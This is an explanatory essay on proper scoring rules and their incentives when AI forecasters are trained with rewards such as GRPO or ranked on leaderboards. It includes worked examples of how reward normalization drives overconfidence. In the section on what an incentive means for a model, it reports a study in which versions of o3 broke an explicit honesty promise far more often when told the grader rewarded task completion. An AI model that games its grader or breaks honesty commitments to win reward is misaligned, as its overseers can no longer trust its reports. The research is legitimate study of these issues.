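# Proper scoring rules and their incentives when AI forecasts are trained or ranked

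## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number. For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 70% chance of winning a runoff election, and the rule computes a score once the result is known. An event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five, so a single score is weak evidence of skill, and graders average over many questions. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect its best score by reporting the probability it believes.

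Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules to check weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes their later spread to economics, where experimenters use them to elicit people's beliefs, and to public forecasting tournaments. AI developers now use the rules as rewards when training language models on questions whose answers have since become known. The rules also underlie leaderboards that compare AI systems with each other and with people. Both uses rely on the mathematical result that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, which holds only under certain conditions.

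### Expected scores

Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability it reports. Write S(q, 1) for the score if the event happens and S(q, 0) for the score if it does not. Judged by the forecaster's own belief, the expected score of a report is

S(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A rule is proper if no report q has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It awards one point when the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. A forecaster who believes an outcome has an 80% chance expects 0.8 points whether they report 51%, 80% or 100%, so the rule doesn't penalize the honest report but gives no incentive to choose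 it over any other report above 50%.

The oldest strictly proper rule in wide use came from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters had to choose between ignoring the verification system and letting it do the forecasting for them, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed to add up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, over every possible outcome. With two outcomes, rain and no rain, his score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for total confidence in the wrong one. Most work on yes-or-no questions now uses the binary form, which counts only the gap for Yes:

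Brier score = (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

It runs from 0 to 1, is exactly half of Brier's original, and lower is better.

The log score goes back to a 1951 lecture by the statistician I. J. Good, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability q, the score is ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and there is no worst score because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Machine-learning papers often flip the sign and call it log loss, for which lower is better.

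Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. An honest report has an expected binary Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A report of 90% has a worse expected score, 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. The 90% report does better in the four cases out of five where the event happens, but it loses more in the fifth than it gained in the other four. The same calculation for a few more reports gives the following results.

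| Report, when the belief is 80% | Expected Brier score (binary) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | 0.526 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

A little algebra gives the price of any misreport. The expected Brier score, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part is there whatever the forecaster reports. The second is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only at q = p. For the log score the corresponding cost is

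p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which information theorists know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It too is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else.

Unlike the Brier score, the log score penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. For someone who believes 80%, reporting either 70% or 90% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. Under the log score, the expected loss is 0.044 for reporting 90% but only 0.026 for reporting 70%, and the loss from overconfidence has no upper limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large public forecasting platform, calculates that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. For this reason, practical systems usually restrict extreme forecasts. Metaculus accepts binary forecasts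 only between 0.1% and 99.9%. Someone who believes 99.99% does best by reporting 99.9%, so forecasters can report honestly only when their beliefs fall within the limits.

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a result due to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage that shows how to construct the rest. It uses a curve that plots an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief, from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. If the rule is strictly proper, this curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. A forecaster who believes p but reports q has an expected score equal to the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at q. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, and the gap at p is the expected score lost by misreporting. Conversely, any bounded, strictly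 convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. Strict propriety therefore makes the honest report the best one, but the designer can choose how steeply the expected score falls as the report moves away from it.

### Which changes leave a rule proper

Designers of contests and training runs usually rescale a Brier or log score, subtract something from it, or divide it by something. Some of these changes are harmless.

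Waghmare and Ziegel state that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding any function of the outcome, does not change which report is best. If the new score is a · S(q, y) + T, and T does not depend on the forecaster's report q, then q affects only the first term of the expected score, so the best q is unchanged. T may depend on the outcome, on the difficulty of the question, or on other people's forecasts, as long as the forecaster's own report cannot affect it. Metaculus's Peer score, which subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters, meets this condition on each question taken separately.

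The Baseline score on Metaculus rescales and shifts the log score so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, honestly reporting 80% has an expected Baseline score of +28, reporting 90% has +21, and reporting 99% has −34. The rescaling changes the values but keeps the reports in the same order as the log score does.

Nonlinear changes to a proper score can remove the incentive to report honestly, even when they look harmless. For example, the square root of a binary Brier score is the distance between forecast and outcome, which many people would find a more natural measure. But a forecaster who believes 80% has an expected distance of 0.32 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%. Lower is better, so claiming certainty gives them a better expected score. Metaculus makes the same point with a score equal to the probability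 given to the correct answer, where higher is better. Someone asked whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by giving the true probability of about 17%.

Multipliers that depend on the outcome cause a similar problem. Atmospheric scientists report skill scores, which express a forecaster's average score as an improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose there is one question, the reference forecast is 30%, and the skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's. The reference scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, so an error of a given size counts over five times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% therefore gets the best expected skill score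 by reporting about 16%. With many independent questions, a single outcome barely changes the divisor, and the gain from misreporting shrinks toward zero, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed for the Brier skill score in 1973.

Timing can cause the same fault. For example, the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes early, but can resolve No only at the end. If a platform averaged each forecaster's score over the time the question was open, the early days would carry more weight when the answer was Yes, and forecasters would score better by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero, so each day has the same weight whatever happens.

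### Calibration and resolution

An average score mixes several things. Murphy separated them, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and his split is still the standard way to read a Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the parts, sort the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose the forecaster gave the value qₖ on nₖ of N questions, and a share fₖ of those events happened. Let b be the base rate, the share of all N events that happened. Then

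- reliability is the average of (fₖ − qₖ)², weighted by nₖ/N
- resolution is the average of (fₖ − b)², with the same weights
- uncertainty is b(1 − b)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so smaller is better. It is zero when events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

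Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that makes the terms easier to understand. The reliability term is how much the Brier score falls when each forecast is replaced with how often the event occurred when that forecast was given. The resolution term is how much these corrected forecasts improve on the score of a constant forecast of the base rate. The uncertainty term is the constant forecast's score.

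Suppose three forecasters each forecast the same 100 questions, 30 of which resolve Yes. The first says 30% every time. The second says 10% on 60 questions, 6 of which resolve Yes, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which resolve Yes. The third sorts the questions into the same two groups but exaggerates, saying 0% on the 60 and 80% on the 40.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score (binary) |
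|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% or 80% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular question. Brier's paper has a similar example, in which it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. He showed that a forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale and 0.21 in the binary form. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half as much.

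A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. The exaggerating forecaster in the third row is worse calibrated than the one who always says 30%, but has a lower Brier score. Young makes this common mistake in *Scoring Rules*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, writing that the lower the Brier score, the better the calibration. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert explain in a note on forecast verification that a statistician can correct calibration after the fact, but that such a correction cannot add resolution. Anyone with the third forecaster's record could change its 0% to 10% and its 80% to 60%, which would match the second forecaster's predictions. No similar correction would help the first forecaster, who gives the same forecast every time.

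Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score, not just squared error, divides into terms of this kind. In practice, when a forecaster uses dozens of different probabilities, few questions share each value, so analysts group nearby values into bins. Siegert notes that Murphy's three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

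### Training on resolved questions, and averaging for a leaderboard

The training set-up in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of outcome-based training. It uses 8,041 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events, 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. For each question, the model is given only material from before a cutoff date, which was January 15 for a question about whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this eight times per question, and the eight probabilities usually differ because sampling from a language model is partly random. A separate system, which doesn't see the forecasts, establishes the outcome from later news. The scoring rule grades each forecast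 against that outcome, and the training algorithm, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so.

A smaller group shows how training is supposed to produce honest forecasts. Say the model produces four forecasts, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the question resolves Yes, the 80% and 90% forecasts beat the group's average and training reinforces them. If it resolves No, training reinforces 60% and 70%. Each question therefore pushes the model's forecasts up or down, depending on how it resolves. Over many comparable questions, 80% of which resolve Yes, these pushes should balance at a forecast of 80%, because the expected reward peaks there. This works only if the pushes stay in proportion to the scores.

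This kind of training has room to improve forecasts, though less than raw Brier scores might suggest. Of the held-out test questions used by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.186 before training with the Brier reward and 0.165 after.

A leaderboard is simpler. Its operator collects every entrant's forecasts on a set of questions, scores them once the outcomes are known, and sorts the entrants by their average scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that averages are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of questions, and the uncertainty term explains why. If only 10% of the questions resolve Yes, a forecaster with no skill can score 0.09 by saying 10% every time, which looks far better than the skilled forecaster's 0.15 in the table above.

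Even when forecasters answer the same questions, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities scores best in the long run under every proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 95% of the time, and one forecaster always says 85% while another always says 99.9%. The Brier score favors the second, whose expected penalty is 0.002 more than that of a 95% forecast, compared with 0.010 more for the first. The log score favors the first, whose extra penalty is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the second. Neither ranking is mistaken, because the two rules weight errors differently, and an operator who chooses a rule also chooses those weights.

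### The conditions

The theorem guarantees that a forecaster with belief p gets the best expected score by reporting q = p, but not that p is accurate. A badly informed forecaster who reports honestly gets a bad score, and the rule guarantees only that any other report would have a worse expected score under the forecaster's own beliefs. A strictly proper rule makes an arrangement incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is the best strategy, only under four assumptions.

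The forecaster must maximize the expected score itself, not a nonlinear function of it, and people often don't. Suppose a risk-averse person is paid 1 dollar minus the binary Brier score and values money by its square root. If they believe an event is 80% likely, they do best to report about 74%. The rule is still strictly proper, but the person is maximizing the expected square root of the payment rather than the expected score. A language model in training doesn't need to want a high score, because the algorithm does the maximizing. The condition is then that the algorithm's updates move the model toward a higher expected score. Any rescaling of the rewards inside the algorithm is therefore suspect, like the skill scores above.

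The set of questions must also be fixed in advance. Strict properness applies to the choice of report on a single question and doesn't determine which questions the forecaster should answer. Young notes that ranking by average Brier score encourages people to forecast only on questions where they expect to beat their current average.

A subtler form of the same problem appears when a model chooses which statement the rule will grade. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual and mathematical questions and to state their confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, honest confidence earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right and reporting its confidence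 honestly. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper rules can create the same incentive with suitable scaling, but that the log score cannot. With the log score in place of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Although both confidences are honest, that is more than the average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer that has an even chance of being right and is labeled 50%.

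A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if forecasters gain nothing from their rank. When there is a prize for first place, they have a reason to maximize their chance of winning instead of their expected score. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the one with the better score on that single question wins a prize, which they split if they tie. If both report 80%, each gets half the prize. If one reports 81% instead, that forecaster wins the whole prize if the event happens, which they believe is 80% likely. The exaggeration slightly worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score but raises their expected winnings from half the prize to four fifths. The numbers are different in real contests, which have many questions and entrants. Metaculus pays tournament prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total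 score, and describes this method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The qualifier is needed because the guarantee for proper scoring rules doesn't carry over exactly to these prizes.

Finally, the forecast must not affect the outcome. The formula for the expected score holds p fixed as q varies, so it doesn't describe the forecaster's choice if publishing a forecast of a bank run can help start one.

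## Three views of how far the guarantee reaches

Researchers and platform operators agree on the theorem but disagree about how much it matters when a training run or leaderboard breaks one of its assumptions. Some think a strictly proper score is enough in practice if there are enough questions. Others think the training process determines what a model learns, regardless of where the rule's optimum lies. A third group thinks rankings and prizes create their own incentives and need mechanisms designed for them. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by distrusting a particular training algorithm but trusting a leaderboard with 1,000 independent questions.

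### Properness is enough in practice

Metaculus tells its forecasters that exaggeration lowers their score on average, though it often raises their score on a single question. Someone who believes 80% and reports 99% gets a Baseline score of +99 if the event happens, compared with +68 for an honest report. But if it doesn't happen, they get −564 instead of −132. Metaculus therefore warns against reading much into single questions, and applies the label "essentially proper" only to tournaments with many independent questions.

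The reasoning behind that condition is the law of large numbers: the average of many independent results settles close to its expected value. A prize for first place depends on rank, so a lucky exaggerator can win it. But luck grows more slowly than skill. Say an honest forecaster has an expected advantage of d per question over a rival, and the difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of s. After m independent questions the expected lead is m · d, but the standard deviation of the lead is only about s · √m. The ratio of the two is

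√m · d/s,

which grows without limit. With enough questions, the forecaster with the best expected score almost always takes first place too, so there is little left to gain by aiming at rank instead.

Suppose every event in a contest has an 80% chance of happening, and one entrant always reports 80% while another always reports 90%. Under the Brier score, the second entrant beats the first by 0.03 on each event that happens and loses by 0.17 on each one that doesn't, so it finishes ahead only if more than 85% of the events happen. The chance of that is 80% with one event, 38% with ten, 8% with 100, and less than one in 10,000 with 1,000.

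Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove a version of this for any number of entrants. Suppose n forecasters report honestly on independent events, and the organizer picks the one with the best total Brier score. The organizer wants a winner whose expected Brier score is within ε of the best entrant's, and accepts a probability δ of failing. Then

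2 ln(n/δ)/ε²

events are enough. With 100 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 1,520 events. With 1,000 forecasters it is about 1,980, so a crowded contest needs only slightly more questions. A close contest needs far more, because halving ε quadruples the number. For ε = 0.02, about as much as training with the Brier reward improved GPT-OSS-120B, the formula gives 38,000 events. This is a worst-case figure. Forecasters who answer the same questions share much of their luck, which is why 1,000 questions were plenty in the example above even though the expected gap was only 0.01.

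However, the proof assumes honest reports. It shows that an organizer can find a nearly best forecaster among honest ones, but not that honesty gives each entrant the best chance of winning, and Frongillo and colleagues note that in general it doesn't. This distinction matters most when forecasters are nearly equal, because d is then close to zero and luck can decide their order even after thousands of questions.

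Some research on training is based on the same confidence in proper rules. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), for example, builds on Damani and colleagues' proof about answers and stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) objects to two recent reward functions because neither is proper, so a model trained on them may have no incentive to be calibrated. The law of large numbers seems to help here too, since the upward and downward pushes from individual questions should average out over a long training run.

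### The training process decides what a model learns

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) distinguishes giving a model the correct incentive for calibration from guaranteeing that it will be calibrated. The guarantee holds only if training finds the best possible policy for the true distribution of questions. In real training, the model and data are limited, the optimizer is imperfect, and users' later questions may differ from those in training.

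One worry is that the algorithm pushes the model toward the wrong target. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used the log score as the reward with several algorithms and found that standard GRPO made models badly overconfident while the others did not. They recommend designing algorithms with unbiased updates, meaning updates that, averaged over outcomes and sampled answers, point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Biased updates are a serious problem for the law-of-large-numbers argument because more data averages out noise but not bias, so a longer run moves the model more reliably toward the wrong target.

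For similar reasons, Turtel and colleagues left out two common parts of training. They did not divide rewards by the spread within each group of rollouts, because the size of the update would then depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample. They also omitted the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, often the model as it was before training. If the reference model's forecast is 60% and the evidence supports 80%, a KL penalty favors a forecast between the two, even though the scoring rule is still strictly proper.

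Another worry is that a reward can favor the right forecast but give the model too little signal to learn to make it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model gives a name and a probability, and is scored with the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used. An honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. Suppose the model's usual guess has a 2% chance of being right, and better reasoning would lead to a name with a 5% chance. The expected reward rises only from 0.0004 to 0.0025, a difference that random variation can easily hide. Adding a point for a correct answer leaves the honest probability as the best report, but makes the gain from the better guess about fifteen times as large, at 0.032. This may be why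 Chandak and colleagues found that this Brier reward alone hurt exploration on hard questions. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they combined the two.

They also criticize yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning often lands on the right side by chance, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Good reasoning should still score better over enough questions, but a real training run stops after a fixed number of steps.

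People who hold this view still want a proper reward, but they deny that it guarantees a calibrated model. Turtel and colleagues compared only strictly proper rules, and they argue that rules with the same ideal optimum can train different forecasters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* therefore recommends checking calibration separately, on data that the model did not train on.

### Rankings and prizes need their own mechanisms

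Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that proper scores work well as payments, but hardly anyone outside experimental labs pays forecasters this way. Organizers prefer a single large prize because it attracts more attention and costs less to administer. Forecasters then care about their chance of finishing first. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and concluded that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. As a result, well-calibrated people can look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value.

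Forecasters can compete for reputation as well as money. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the example of the title "Superforecaster", which carries prestige and career benefits and whose holders are drawn from the top 2% of forecasters on the platform Good Judgment Open. If the reputation is worth more than the cash, a better formula for dividing the cash won't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

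Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one in which the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, can be strictly incentive-compatible. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so a forecaster can't always strictly prefer the honest one. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. The theorem doesn't show that forecasters can gain by misreporting, because a contest that always gave the prize to the same person would also fail to be strictly incentive-compatible, even though no report could change who wins. The evidence that they can gain comes from models of particular contests.

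The stronger objection to relying on many questions is that they are often not independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider a system that made forecasts in September 2024 about politics and economics in 2025, when many of the answers depended on the coming presidential election. In an extreme version, each candidate has a 50% chance, and 100 questions all resolve Yes if one wins and No if the other does, so they are no better than a single question for picking the best forecaster. An honest forecaster reports 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who reports 100% throughout gets either a perfect score of 0 or a score of 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler beats every honest entrant half the time.

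Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that a single election can affect only one period. The law of large numbers would then help somewhat, but the relevant sample size would be the number of periods, which is likely to be small.

### What an incentive means for a model

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a model need not come to value reward. A model can learn to forecast this way without knowing that its forecasts are scored. On this view, saying that a scoring rule "gives a model an incentive" is shorthand for the average direction in which training with that rule updates the model.

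GRPO compares a model's rollouts with one another, but the contest argument does not apply to this comparison. Subtracting the group's average score preserves the differences between rollouts' scores and adds no bonus for coming first. The comparison itself therefore gives the model no incentive to exaggerate, although there would be one if the developer rewarded rank.

Some models seem to pay attention to how they are graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty.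 For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tasks involved coding rather than forecasting, but a model like this could deliberately exaggerate its forecasts if it believed that only first place counted. In mid-2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it was unclear whether language models did anything like this when forecasting.

Developers, by contrast, clearly want to win. *Unconscious Economics* (Lagerros, 2019) lists three ways incentives affect behavior: people consciously respond to them, rewards unconsciously reinforce habits, and selection favors those who happen to behave in the rewarded way. Training works mostly by reinforcement. Developers add conscious choice and selection when they decide what to build, which version to keep and what to submit.

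Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. His model of the games could have reflected his honest beliefs, because he acted strategically only afterward, when he chose what to submit.

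Selection can have the same effect even when no forecaster acts strategically. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which an event has a 50% chance and three forecasters report 10%, 50% and 90%. The forecaster who reports 50% is the best but is certain to lose. A developer who tests three versions of a system like this on that event and keeps the top scorer will always discard the best one. The best version would win with many independent questions, but it might not with many questions about one election. Paleka and colleagues stress that systems can exploit a benchmark's weaknesses in this way without anyone intending it.

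Benchmarks outside forecasting have a similar influence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential evaluations, many of which only mark answers right or wrong. Under that scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who want good results on such tests therefore have a reason to keep the models that guess, regardless of any goals the models have.

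A strictly proper training reward doesn't stop a developer from adjusting or selecting forecasts after training to rank higher on a leaderboard. A perfectly designed prize also wouldn't fix a biased training algorithm.

### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions, though not on every question.

| Question | If properness is enough | If training decides | If rankings distort |
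|---|---|---|---|
| Do different algorithms with the same proper reward give equally calibrated models? | Yes, with enough data | Not if an algorithm's updates are biased | No prediction |
| Do different strictly proper rules train different forecasters? | Only slightly | Yes, even with the same data and model | No prediction |
| Why might a forecaster stay close to the base rate? | It knows nothing more | Training gave it too little to learn from | It shouldn't, if only first place counts |
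| Do more questions stop exaggeration from paying? | Yes, if they are independent | No prediction | Only partly, when rivals are close or questions correlated |
| Can one rule serve for both training and ranking? | Yes | Only if it also trains well | Only with a separately designed prize |

The views also differ on forecasters who never misreport a belief but still game their scores. Some skip hard questions to protect an average score. Sempere and Lawsen point out that when forecasters are scored by their total relative to others, they benefit from copying the community's forecast on questions they know nothing about. Someone who thinks properness is enough can treat these as administrative problems. An operator can require an answer to every question, and Metaculus already hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Someone more worried about rankings would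 expect entrants to find other ways to rise in them without forecasting better.

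## Does the training algorithm preserve the rule's incentive?

Different training algorithms can turn the same proper reward into very different forecasters, and the best-documented cause is a single division. GRPO takes the rewards r₁ to r_G that the scoring rule gives to a question's G rollouts, the model's sampled answers, and converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε).

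Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training reinforces rollouts with positive advantages and discourages those with negative ones, more strongly when the advantage is further from zero. The variant Dr. GRPO, now common in forecasting work, omits the division and uses Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Suppose a group has two rollouts, one forecasting 65% and the other 75%. The reward is the negative binary Brier score, and 70% of comparable events happen. Both forecasts are five percentage points from that rate, so a sound algorithm should favor neither.

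| Outcome | Reward for 65% | Reward for 75% | Advantage of 75%, no division | Advantage of 75%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.1225 | −0.0625 | +0.03 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | −0.4225 | −0.5625 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Average | −0.2125 | −0.2125 | 0 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the small gain in the Yes cases exactly balances the larger loss in the No cases. With it, the gain and the loss are the same size, and since Yes is more common, training favors the 75% report. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The rollouts are then like two forecasters competing for a single prize, where the margin of victory doesn't matter.

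### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Training algorithms of this type estimate how to change the model's parameters by multiplying each rollout's reward by a gradient gᵢ, the direction of change that would make rollout i more probable. The average of gᵢ over the model's own rollouts is zero because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to 1. Subtracting a number from the reward therefore doesn't change the average estimate, provided the number doesn't depend on rollout i.

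The group mean almost meets this condition. It contains the other rollouts' rewards, which are harmless, and rollout i's own reward with a weight of 1/G. The expected update is therefore

E[gᵢ · (rᵢ − mean(r))] = (1 − 1/G) · E[gᵢ · rᵢ].

Subtracting the average reward of all eight rollouts from each rollout's reward makes the average update seven eighths as long as it would be without the subtraction, but does not change its direction. Bereket and Leskovec prove this for yes-or-no questions. They also tested REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of only the other rollouts, so it does not shorten the average update.

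### Why dividing by the spread moves the target

All the rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. In the table above, the standard deviation is 0.03 after a Yes and 0.07 after a No. Dividing by it causes the same problem as in the skill scores described earlier, whose divisor also changes with the outcome.

Let p be the true probability given the available evidence, and q a rollout's report. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average advantage of reporting q as

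p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and typical spread of the group's scores when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as replacing the true weights p and 1 − p with p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀. Their simulations showed that σ₀ exceeds σ₁ once the reports gather above 50%, which reduces the weight on the outcome that punishes overconfidence.

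A short calculation from the published approximation gives the size of the distortion. The paper does not state this result, and the calculation also assumes that the reports are narrowly spread around a single value q and that ε is negligible.

For any smooth, strictly proper rule, the expected score p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0) peaks at q = p, so its slope there is zero. If S′ is the slope of the score as the report changes,

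p · S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S′(p, 0) = 0.

The two slopes therefore have opposite signs, and their sizes are in the ratio (1 − p) to p. The sizes are 2(1 − p) and 2p for the Brier reward, and 1/p and 1/(1 − p) for the log score, which is the same ratio. Under any proper rule, a small change in a report near 70% moves the No score by seven units for every three it moves the Yes score.

This holds at every probability, so in a group clustered around q the spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − q) to q. The distorted weights are then proportional to p/(1 − q) and (1 − p)/q, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probability that training now aims at:

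effective target = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If the true probability is 70% and the model already reports about 70%, the target is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. Once the reports reach 84.5%, the target becomes 92.7%, and after that 96.7%. The target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports, so each round multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the forecast drifts toward 100%. The forecast for an event with a 51% chance also drifts toward 100%, but more slowly, and forecasts for events with a chance below 50% drift toward 0%.

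The drift has the same direction in small groups. When the reports are close together, the reward is almost linear in the report, so a rollout's normalized advantage is roughly the number of standard deviations by which its report exceeds the group's average, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. Averaged over the two outcomes, the advantage is (2p − 1) times that number, which is positive for reports above the average whenever p is above 50%. In the two-rollout table, the higher report's average advantage is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

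The drift can improve forecasts at first. A model that reports 20% when the truth is 70% has a target of 37%, which is still too low but closer to the truth. Its reports will later rise past 70%. The effect is also weaker when reports are widely scattered. When Bereket and Leskovec simulated a model that chose its forecasts uniformly at random, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones, and the bias appeared as the forecasts became concentrated. Training therefore looks sound until the model's forecasts become more consistent.

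They conjectured that the problem extends to all strictly proper rules, and the calculation supports this for smooth rules and closely spaced reports. A developer can't avoid the drift by switching from the log score to the Brier score, because the rule's shape cancels out.

In forecasting, the division changes which answer is best. It does much less damage in mathematics, the field GRPO's designers developed it for. A given answer to a mathematical question is always right or always wrong, so there is no second outcome to reweight, and the division changes only how much weight each question gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the division changes the objective from the success rate to 2 arcsin √(success rate). The same improvement then counts about five times as much on a question the model gets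 right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

### Training with and without the division

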